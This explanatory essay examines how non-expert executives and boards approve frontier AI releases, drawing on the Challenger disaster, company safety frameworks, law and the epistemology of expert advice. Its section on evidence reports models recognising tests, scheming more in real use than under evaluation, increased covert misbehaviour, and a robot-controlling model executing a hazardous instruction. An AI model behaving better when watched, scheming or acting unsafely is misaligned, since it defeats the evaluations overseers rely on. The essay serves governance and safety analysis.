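# When non-expert leaders approve deployments of frontier AI models

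## The problem of approving what one cannot check

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is an example from late 2026. Before a developer releases such a model, somebody makes a go/no-go decision, which is the formal choice to release it, hold it back, or release it under conditions. The approver is the person or body whose consent the release needs, such as a chief executive or a board committee. Much of the evidence an approver receives is technical and comes from several sciences, so hardly anyone could check all of it personally. Older industries have faced the same difficulty for decades, and spaceflight offers an unusually well-documented case of a decision that went wrong.

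### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986 (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). All seven people aboard died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the physical cause to a joint in the right solid rocket motor, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas.

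NASA approved shuttle launches through four levels of review. Contractors certified their hardware in writing (Level IV). Project managers at NASA's centres (Level III) passed the certification up to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich (Level II), and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, was responsible for the final review (Level I). Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the rocket motors under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

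On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch time next morning might be about 26°F. On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F and soot had blown past the first seal. At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time the engineers told Marshall by telephone that they favoured a delay. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, advised his superior Stanley Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz did not, and testified that the decision was his own.

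A second conference began at 8:45 p.m. The engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber, making it move into place too slowly to seal the joint. He could not quantify the danger when asked. Somebody on the line pointed out that a joint had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

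Marshall's managers reacted badly. George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, gave his own interpretation of the data. He later said he had thought Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that following it might mean waiting until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed the photographs of the soot again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and at about 11 p.m. one of them, Joseph Kilminster, read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether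 anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Later that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but they did not mention the O-rings. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning, with the launch pad at 36°F, according to Amy Shira Teitel. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

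### Four separate failures

Several different things went wrong, and each needs its own repair, so "managers overruled engineers" is too simple a description. Boisjoly himself told the Commission that management has every right to hear an engineer and then decide.

One was the presentation of the evidence. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F. When the undamaged flights are included, damage occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Four flights are a small sample, and the Rogers Commission relied heavily on them in calling damage below 65°F almost a certainty, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had made the comparison (later analysts have argued about the charts themselves). Some evidence was also lost as reports moved up the management chain. An 18-page analysis from February 1985 included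 a warning that low temperature made leakage more likely, but the version that reached Level I was one page long and did not mention temperature.

The burden of proof also shifted on 27 January, without anyone announcing it, and Lund said he noticed only days later. In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was fit to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The data were inconclusive, so neither side could have proved its case. Earlier flights had leaked without disaster, which made it impossible to show that the next one must fail but did not make it safe. When the evidence is this thin, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case.

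The objection also never reached Aldrich or Moore. Mulloy's defence was that the seals were a Level III matter, that Level III had resolved it, and that no written launch rule forbade the flight. This is coherent on its own terms, but it meant that the people who had just argued for launching decided what Aldrich and Moore should hear. Similar information had failed to reach the two men for months. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row, and neither man knew of the constraint or the waivers.

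Finally, nobody in the discussion had the job of questioning its conclusions. The Rogers Commission noted that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. No one had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware, so to object effectively, that office would have had to oppose its own superior.

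The Rogers Commission thought the Challenger launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The officials agreed, but they were testifying after seven deaths and could hardly have answered otherwise. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2006), in a chapter of Dick and Launius's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, argues that the Commission put too much weight on the failings of individual middle managers. Engineers and managers had together accepted O-ring damage for years, calculating before each flight that the margin was sufficient, and they had followed the rules while doing so. Senior officials depended on the project groups for both data and interpretation, so they received a settled view that the problem was tolerable. If Vaughan is right, Reinartz might have stopped this launch by passing on the objection, but the next launch would have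 been just as exposed.

### What the approver of an AI model accepts

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards lower the risk of a released model, and include training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and restricting who has access. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. A company might set one at the point where a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The danger that remains with every safeguard in place is the residual risk, which the approver accepts by signing. At release, the developer describes the tests and safeguards in a public document called a system card.

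Developers agree more on terminology than on practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that some developers halt a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add protections. Developers often leave no safety margin for testing errors. They also tend to judge each risk separately, with no stated method for deciding whether the risks are acceptable together, so an approver may be accepting a combined risk that nobody has assessed.

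### Why the evidence is hard even for specialists

Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that fails to design a working cyberattack may be unable to, but the testers may also have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools, or the model may have held back. Behavioural tests therefore set only a lower bound on ability unless the model cooperates, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Shuttle flights had a similar weakness as evidence. Two dozen safe returns showed that the joint could hold, but the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared inferring safety from them to Russian roulette.

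No single score measures how dangerous a model is. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, so a test of knowledge alone can overstate the risk. A refusal rate can understate the risk if the model refuses nearly every dangerous request but gives usable instructions on the few it answers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, keeps such measures separate for this reason, and because their units differ and cannot sensibly be added.

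A further problem is that a model, unlike a rocket's O-ring, may behave differently when it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from developers' own publications. Anthropic, for example, found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard software benchmark, against under 1% of real conversations. Such recognition can affect behaviour. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour.

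Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of how this could affect a release decision. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the company's limit for real use is 10%, so the model appears to pass. But if being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5 + 20 = 25%, well over the limit. Averaging more runs does not expose the problem, because a model that behaves well only under test can have the same average as one that behaves moderately well everywhere. Somebody has to measure the scheming rate separately in tests and in real use.

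It is uncertain how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that one open-weight model acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of those in which it did not. This is a correlation, and the study found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer, but it still carried out the hazardous instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results, including one in which adding or removing explicit suspicion had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Test results may therefore still be informative, but an approver cannot simply read them as forecasts. *Evaluation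 Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that developers who base a safety claim on benchmarks should specify which form of test awareness they measured.

The methods for testing models keep changing. Marshall and Thiokol had a record of flights with the same basic joint, however they used it. A new model has no record of its own, and its testers may have changed their tasks, tools or scoring since the last release, so a change in score may reflect the test as much as the model. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change, and note that there is little guidance on how to present risk estimates usably while being honest about uncertainty.

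### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert, in this setting, is someone who cannot personally check the technical evidence in question, whatever their skill in other fields. A leading AI researcher may be a layperson about pathogens, and a virologist may be unable to tell whether testers prompted a model competently. A lawyer on the board may understand neither subject but know best who answers for the decision and what they must have asked before signing. Even for the single problem of presenting risk estimates, Ziosi and colleagues call for risk modellers, measurement specialists and experts in fields such as biosecurity, a range of expertise that no one approver has.

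Approvers who cannot check the evidence may lack different things. Jesse Moore lacked information. At a review in 1985, managers told him that a higher pressure in the leak test would reduce O-ring erosion. They did not tell him that the higher pressure was already in use on four nozzle joints, all of which had eroded, or that another critical joint had no dependable backup seal. The Rogers Commission concluded that he was misled, though nobody had intended to deceive him. He needed rules requiring managers to report these facts to him, because a course in rocket engineering would not have supplied them.

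Ice on the launch tower was a different hazard that same morning. It had formed overnight, and Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle orbiter, had only hours to work out where the ice might fly at ignition, with no data from comparable launches. At the 9 a.m. meeting Rockwell would not assure NASA that the launch was safe, but it did not plainly oppose the launch either, and Aldrich went ahead. The Rogers Commission found that Rockwell's position was ambiguous and that the company did not feel it had had enough time. Starting the analysis earlier or delaying the launch would have given it more.

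Lack of skill is harder to fix than lack of information or time. A director without biological training could have the complete results of a pathogen evaluation and a free month to read them, and still might not be able to tell whether the model lacks an ability or the test failed to find it. The director needs an adviser, and a reason to trust that adviser that does not depend on checking the biology.

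Sometimes no adviser knows the answer. The Rogers Commission found that before the Challenger accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. Better reporting, a longer countdown and more training for Moore could have revealed this, but only further testing could have shown how the joint worked.

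## Who approves a frontier model, and what they know

At the large AI developers, executives decide whether to deploy a model, on the advice of specialists who work for them. Directors can usually intervene, but the companies' published rules seldom require their consent. OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it approves models, and several of the people involved testified under oath in a 2026 lawsuit, so outsiders can trace much of the process from the first test to the board.

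### From the testers to the chief executive at OpenAI

A safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version was still current in August 2026, when the company began rewriting it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

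The approval chain begins with the staff who test models and build safeguards. About 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in spring 2026, according to Lopatto and Field's coverage of the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Separate teams handled guardrails and evaluations, the Preparedness Framework, alignment (training models to act on human values), the rules of model behaviour, and investigations. The *Financial Times* later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

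Before a release, staff run automated tests and submit the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and can first ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

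The advisory group cannot hold the model back. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. OpenAI states that leadership may decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members, who serve for one year, and the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. These terms suit a chief executive who wants good advice, but if the chief executive does not want it, the group can resist only through the board.

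### What OpenAI's board can do

The board's Safety and Security Committee comes next. Under the Preparedness Framework, it receives "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can demand reports from leadership. The power to reverse a decision "where necessary" belongs to the full board. OpenAI had described a larger role for the committee in September 2024. Peters reported then that, according to the company, the committee and the full board could together delay a release until their safety concerns were addressed.

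The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the reorganisation in return for a set of commitments. The committee is part of the nonprofit's board and can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the reorganisation, the Preparedness Framework still did not reflect any of these changes almost a year later.

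It is unclear whether a release needs the committee's consent or whether the committee can only veto it. In September 2026 Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) credited the committee with "final authority" over new models, while Fortune (2025) had described an authority to halt them. The difference matters when a committee fails to act because it is busy, badly informed or divided, since inaction blocks a release that needs its consent but allows one that it can only veto. The Preparedness Framework describes something closer to a veto. The critics' report calls the committee's power "an approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which sounds more like consent, but OpenAI has neither published the contract behind it nor explained which actions it covers.

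The framework has other, smaller gaps. It does not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group or restrict whom the chief executive may designate. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure. It also does not say when the committee's review must take place, so a review after release would comply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for deployment decisions but does not commit to saying who made them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary that accompanied the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, does not name an approver.

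In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. For EU purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees severe risks. The framework gives no procedure for handling an objection from that board to a release that OpenAI's chief executive has approved. For details of who decides, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily. Violating the newer framework can bring penalties under California law, but it is unclear whether the cross-reference makes the approval chain itself enforceable.

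### How the committee works

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He said in May 2026 that it holds a large review meeting before each major release. The company submits materials for the meeting, and the committee follows up with memos asking for more evidence.

Kolter also testified at the Musk trial, in remarks that the critics' report reproduces. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that the company had not pushed back. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information before its final review, and the wait for an answer had delayed the model. The previous autumn, he had declined to tell an interviewer whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed anything, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter is describing his own committee, and the public does not know which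 models it delayed, for how long or why. Still, he was under oath, and two formal delays are more than any other frontier developer's board has publicly claimed.

The power to request information may be the more useful one. A committee can ask for another test without declaring the model unsafe, and the burden of proof stays with the company until the answer arrives. On the night before the Challenger launch, the burden was on Thiokol's engineers to show that launching was unsafe.

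A committee can only ask about things it already has some idea about, however. Under the arrangements OpenAI announced in 2024, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Jesse Moore at NASA also depended on briefings from the people who ran the programme, and they left out facts he needed. OpenAI's committee has the right to demand reports, which helps if someone has time to read them and notice what is missing, but its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Such staff may exist without the public knowing, and OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a headcount.

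The committee has a wider remit than the Safety Advisory Group. Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including harm to users' mental health from badly designed chatbots. Such harm would usually fall below the Preparedness Framework's severity threshold, so the committee cannot count on the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports to cover it.

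### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, must agree on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Before going ahead, they must send their decision, the reports behind it and any internal or external feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders without shares in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Neither body has to approve the release, but the board must approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust. The version Anthropic issued in February 2026 centres on regular public risk reports.

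A second approval is most useful when the two approvers want different things. Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is also its chief science officer and co-founded the company with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. He may well be the person at the company best able to judge the evidence, but he shares its interest in releasing models, which an outside trustee or safety inspector would not.

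Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a stricter rule but is less clear about who approves a release. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model that has reached a threshold needs a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. General release can go ahead only after the appropriate Google governance body has found the safety case adequate, so on paper the model stays unreleased if nobody acts. The framework does not specify which body that is. The February 2025 version mentioned three internal councils as possibilities, including one devoted to the safety of highly advanced AI. An outsider cannot tell from this who sits on the deciding body, whether its members are also responsible for the product, or who could overrule them.

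### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The four other American developers gave shorter accounts in the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft's staff send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, and must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the risk that remains. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. At Meta, research and product teams review the model, joined by reviewers from other disciplines when needed. An unnamed "leadership team" then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

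Amazon is more specific about who must be told when a model exceeds a critical threshold. The evaluators must report it to the senior vice president responsible for building the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX bought in 2026, has a framework that assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but doesn't describe a body that approves releases. None of the four gives the board of directors a defined role in individual releases.

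Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tried to quantify such differences in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The governance criteria concern who decides, who is responsible for challenging the decision, whether anyone audits the process, and how the board oversees it. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting provisions a competitor had already written.

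The grades assess companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, so a company could score well with an excellent framework that nobody follows, or badly despite careful habits. The percentages also depend on how the graders weighted each criterion, so small gaps between companies mean little. The low maximum score is more informative, because even a company credited with its rivals' best ideas would score only about half the available marks.

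### How expert the approvers are

The term "non-expert" fits some approvers much better than others. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Kaplan was a professor of theoretical physics. Either could question his staff closely about how they ran an evaluation. Sam Altman, who decides on releases as OpenAI's chief executive, dropped out of a computer science degree at Stanford and made his career in start-ups and investment. The committee that reviews OpenAI's releases can therefore draw on more technical training than he has.

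When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members were the board's chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, as chief executive, was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's projects. By that September he had left, and Kolter was chairing a committee of four. Kolter researches AI safety and how well machine learning systems withstand attack. D'Angelo co-founded and runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Seligman was general counsel of Sony Corporation. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who previously led the National Security Agency, had joined the board as OpenAI sought more experience in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2024).

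Paul Christiano joined them in September 2026, as the OpenAI Foundation confirms on its site. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the now standard technique of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. Few people would be harder to mislead about a test result. He has also warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

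Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the Foundation's announcement describes him as a full director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer at the company. The distinction matters because Kolter had until then been the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so all the others were overseeing a board they belonged to. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI had until October 2026 to find a second such director, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement.

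Even this committee has no biologist, though its members' published careers cover cyberattacks and AI research, the other two dangers in the Preparedness Framework, well. Christiano and Kolter could probably tell whether testers had got the best performance out of a model, but they need an adviser to tell them whether its answers would help somebody grow a pathogen. Seligman needs an adviser on both questions. Christiano's government work included evaluations relevant to national security, so he should at least know whom to ask. A committee like this is a set of partial experts, and its competence on a given release depends on which danger is in question and whether the member who understands that danger has read the file.

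### The comparison with an audit committee

Kolter has compared his committee with a corporate audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts. The comparison is partly apt, because audit committee members work part-time and question the managers and accountants who drew up the accounts rather than recalculating them. But in the United States, audit committees also have legal powers and duties, which Congress strengthened in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

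The most important difference is that a listed company's audit committee has an outside auditor, while OpenAI's committee has no equivalent in the published rules. The audit committee appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work, and the auditor reports directly to it. Management, whose figures are being examined, cannot dismiss an auditor it finds awkward. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants it and when they are "available and feasible", and the Safety Advisory Group may seek an independent opinion on the evidence. In both cases, people inside the company make the choice, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group first.

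An audit committee may also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company has to pay for them. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general are partly similar, since they require the company to give the nonprofit the resources and staff it reasonably needs. But Congress let the audit committee decide what it needs, and the public cannot see who decides what OpenAI's nonprofit needs.

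The Act requires a listed company to disclose whether its audit committee includes at least one financial expert and, if not, to explain why. Regulators define an expert by criteria such as understanding of accounting standards and experience with comparable accounts. No frontier developer has a matching duty. Readers can work out from OpenAI's flattering biographies of its new directors that the committee has no biologist, but OpenAI does not have to say so. An AI version of the rule would be cheap, but it would need a separate answer for each type of danger, because a committee with one "AI expert" could still lack expertise in pathogens.

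Finally, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. OpenAI's chief executive accepts the residual risk of a release under the framework, but the framework does not require a signed public statement or confirmation from the chief executive that the committee has been told about serious problems. The disclosure statement seems the part of the American certificate most worth copying. On the night before the Challenger launch, no document required Reinartz and Mulloy to state that they had told Aldrich everything serious.

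Approving a model differs from auditing accounts in two ways. Auditors check a company's past figures against standards that the profession has argued over for decades. A release committee has to judge what a new model will do, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the field has no stable scientific consensus on how to do this. Audit committees also do not decide whether to launch products. If Kolter's committee really can stop a release, it has a more direct power than an audit committee does, but much weaker methods for finding out when to use it.

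### Releases that go around the approver

A model can reach users without going through its approver. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on users in India without the board's approval.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the Deployment Safety Board at the Musk trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model in question had posed a huge risk. She was concerned about the precedent, because a company needs to know that people reliably follow its safety processes before it has a model for which they are essential. Musk's lawyers had called her, as Piedmont Exedra reported, and under questioning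 by OpenAI's side she agreed that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, described another way around the board in a video deposition for the same trial. She said Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She also said she did not believe he had been telling the truth, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). This is one former executive's testimony about a private conversation, and she and Altman had been on difficult terms. Whatever he meant, the episode shows how important the seemingly administrative question of whether a model needs review can be.

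OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to significant changes in how people can use an existing one. When it is unclear whether a model falls under the rules, the Safety Advisory Group decides, rather than whoever is in a hurry to launch. This only partly fixes the problem, because leadership can still act without the group. An internal OpenAI rule also might not have caught the test in India, since a partner company ran it with its own copy of the model.

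### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far focused on making companies publish their procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover the company's internal governance and explain how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. By the time of release, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and fines run up to $1 million per violation. The statute lets the company decide who approves a release and what that person must know.

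New York came closer to regulating the decision to deploy. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The remaining duties, which take effect in January 2027, are again mainly to publish a framework and report incidents.

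The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements for a company's internal organisation. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Meta has refused. Signatories promise to release a model only after determining that its severe risks are acceptable. They must also divide responsibility within the company: someone in executive management owns each risk, someone else supports and monitors the work, a supervisory body such as a board committee oversees it, and another function, such as internal audit, provides assurance that these arrangements work. Each must have adequate resources and access to information. The developer has to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, explaining why it found the risks acceptable. The directors of OpenAI Ireland acquired their role through the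 Code. The Code does not require the supervisory body to vote on individual releases, and the public sees at most a summary of the report.

Unlike any of these laws, OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general give a body outside the company's management the power to halt a release. They apply to no other company, and exist only because OpenAI needed permission to reorganise. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI can leave the whole decision to their executives.

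## What a non-expert can learn from expert advice

Executives who approve a model have to decide how far to believe the specialists who advise them. Plato raised a similar problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the question an influential modern form in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice who will remain a novice can be justified in trusting one expert over another when the two disagree.

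Goldman was partly answering another philosopher, John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman accepted that laypeople seldom share the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argued that they may have separate grounds for thinking those reasons are good. He listed five possible sources of such grounds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

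### Judging the arguments

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot check it and exoteric if the novice can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and so is the step from the premises to the conclusion. Most of a pathogen evaluation is esoteric to a director with no background in biology.

The director can still watch two experts argue. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any in return, Goldman thinks a novice may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. He calls this advantage dialectical superiority and warns against confusing it with quick, smooth answers, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give without knowing much.

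The method picks out the better-informed speaker, so it is little use when nobody has the crucial information. A listener who scored the Challenger teleconference this way might well have favoured launching, because Roger Boisjoly was right but lacked the data to win the argument. The method also needs two opposing speakers, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require anyone to argue against the advisory group's recommendation.

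### Counting the experts who agree

It seems natural to trust a conclusion more if several experts share it. Goldman used probability theory to show when this is a mistake. Suppose that X says a model is safe. How much this should move a novice depends on a likelihood ratio:

P(X says "safe" | it is safe) ÷ P(X says "safe" | it is not safe)

If Y then agrees, the novice should multiply that ratio by a second one:

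P(Y agrees with X | it is safe) ÷ P(Y agrees with X | it is not safe)

If Y copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement counts only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake, either through a separate experiment or by working through objections that X had not considered.

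The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group all start from the same Capabilities Report. If the testers prompted the model badly, every member who trusts the report is misled in the same way, and their unanimous agreement is hardly better evidence than the testers' own opinion. The group's power to ask for outside testing is valuable partly because it can give members evidence that doesn't depend on those testers.

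Voting does not remove an error that all the voters share. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes 15 practitioners who predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. All had at least two years' experience with such tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Their most confident answers were no more accurate. Perhaps nobody can predict such tests well, but a manager who saw 15 experienced people agree could not have known that.

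Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, since an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and beliefs it considers fundamental. AI evaluation has no settled methods to certify, so credentials are less useful there.

### Interests and track records

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. The analyses reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofits sponsored them and 5% of the time when drug companies did. This gap could arise without anyone lying, because a company can choose to fund the studies it expects to be favourable.

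If only one of two experts has a conflict of interest, Goldman advises non-experts to prefer the other. But most of the people who test a frontier model before release work for its developer, so the approver may have no independent expert to prefer. The approver also can't tell from the testers' employer alone how much to discount their findings, because an evaluation team may take pride in finding problems that its employer would rather not have.

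Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. A novice can't now assess a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anybody there on that day will be able to check it. People who are repeatedly right about such things must know something, and a novice can see this without learning astronomy. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for others.

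Claims about a model's safety can seldom be checked like this. If a company withholds a model, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. If the company releases it and nothing terrible happens, the model may have been safe, or the company may have taken a one-in-twenty risk and been lucky. The space shuttle's safe flights before Challenger likewise did not settle whether the shuttle was safe.

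When people get no feedback, they do not learn whom to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions the adviser established a track record, for example by always arguing for the right answer or always for the wrong one, and the researchers measured its influence in the fifth. Participants who had seen the correct answer after each discussion followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Among those who had not, the figures were 38% and 48%, so being wrong every time did not reduce the adviser's influence.

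A company could create some of the missing feedback by asking evaluators to write down what they expect each test to show before running it, or to predict how many serious failures outsiders will find in the safeguards during the first month after release. After several releases, a director with no technical training could see whose predictions had come true. Accurate predictions wouldn't prove that an evaluator has good judgement about a rare catastrophe, but a poor record would be a reason to be more cautious about that evaluator's advice.

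### Replies to Goldman

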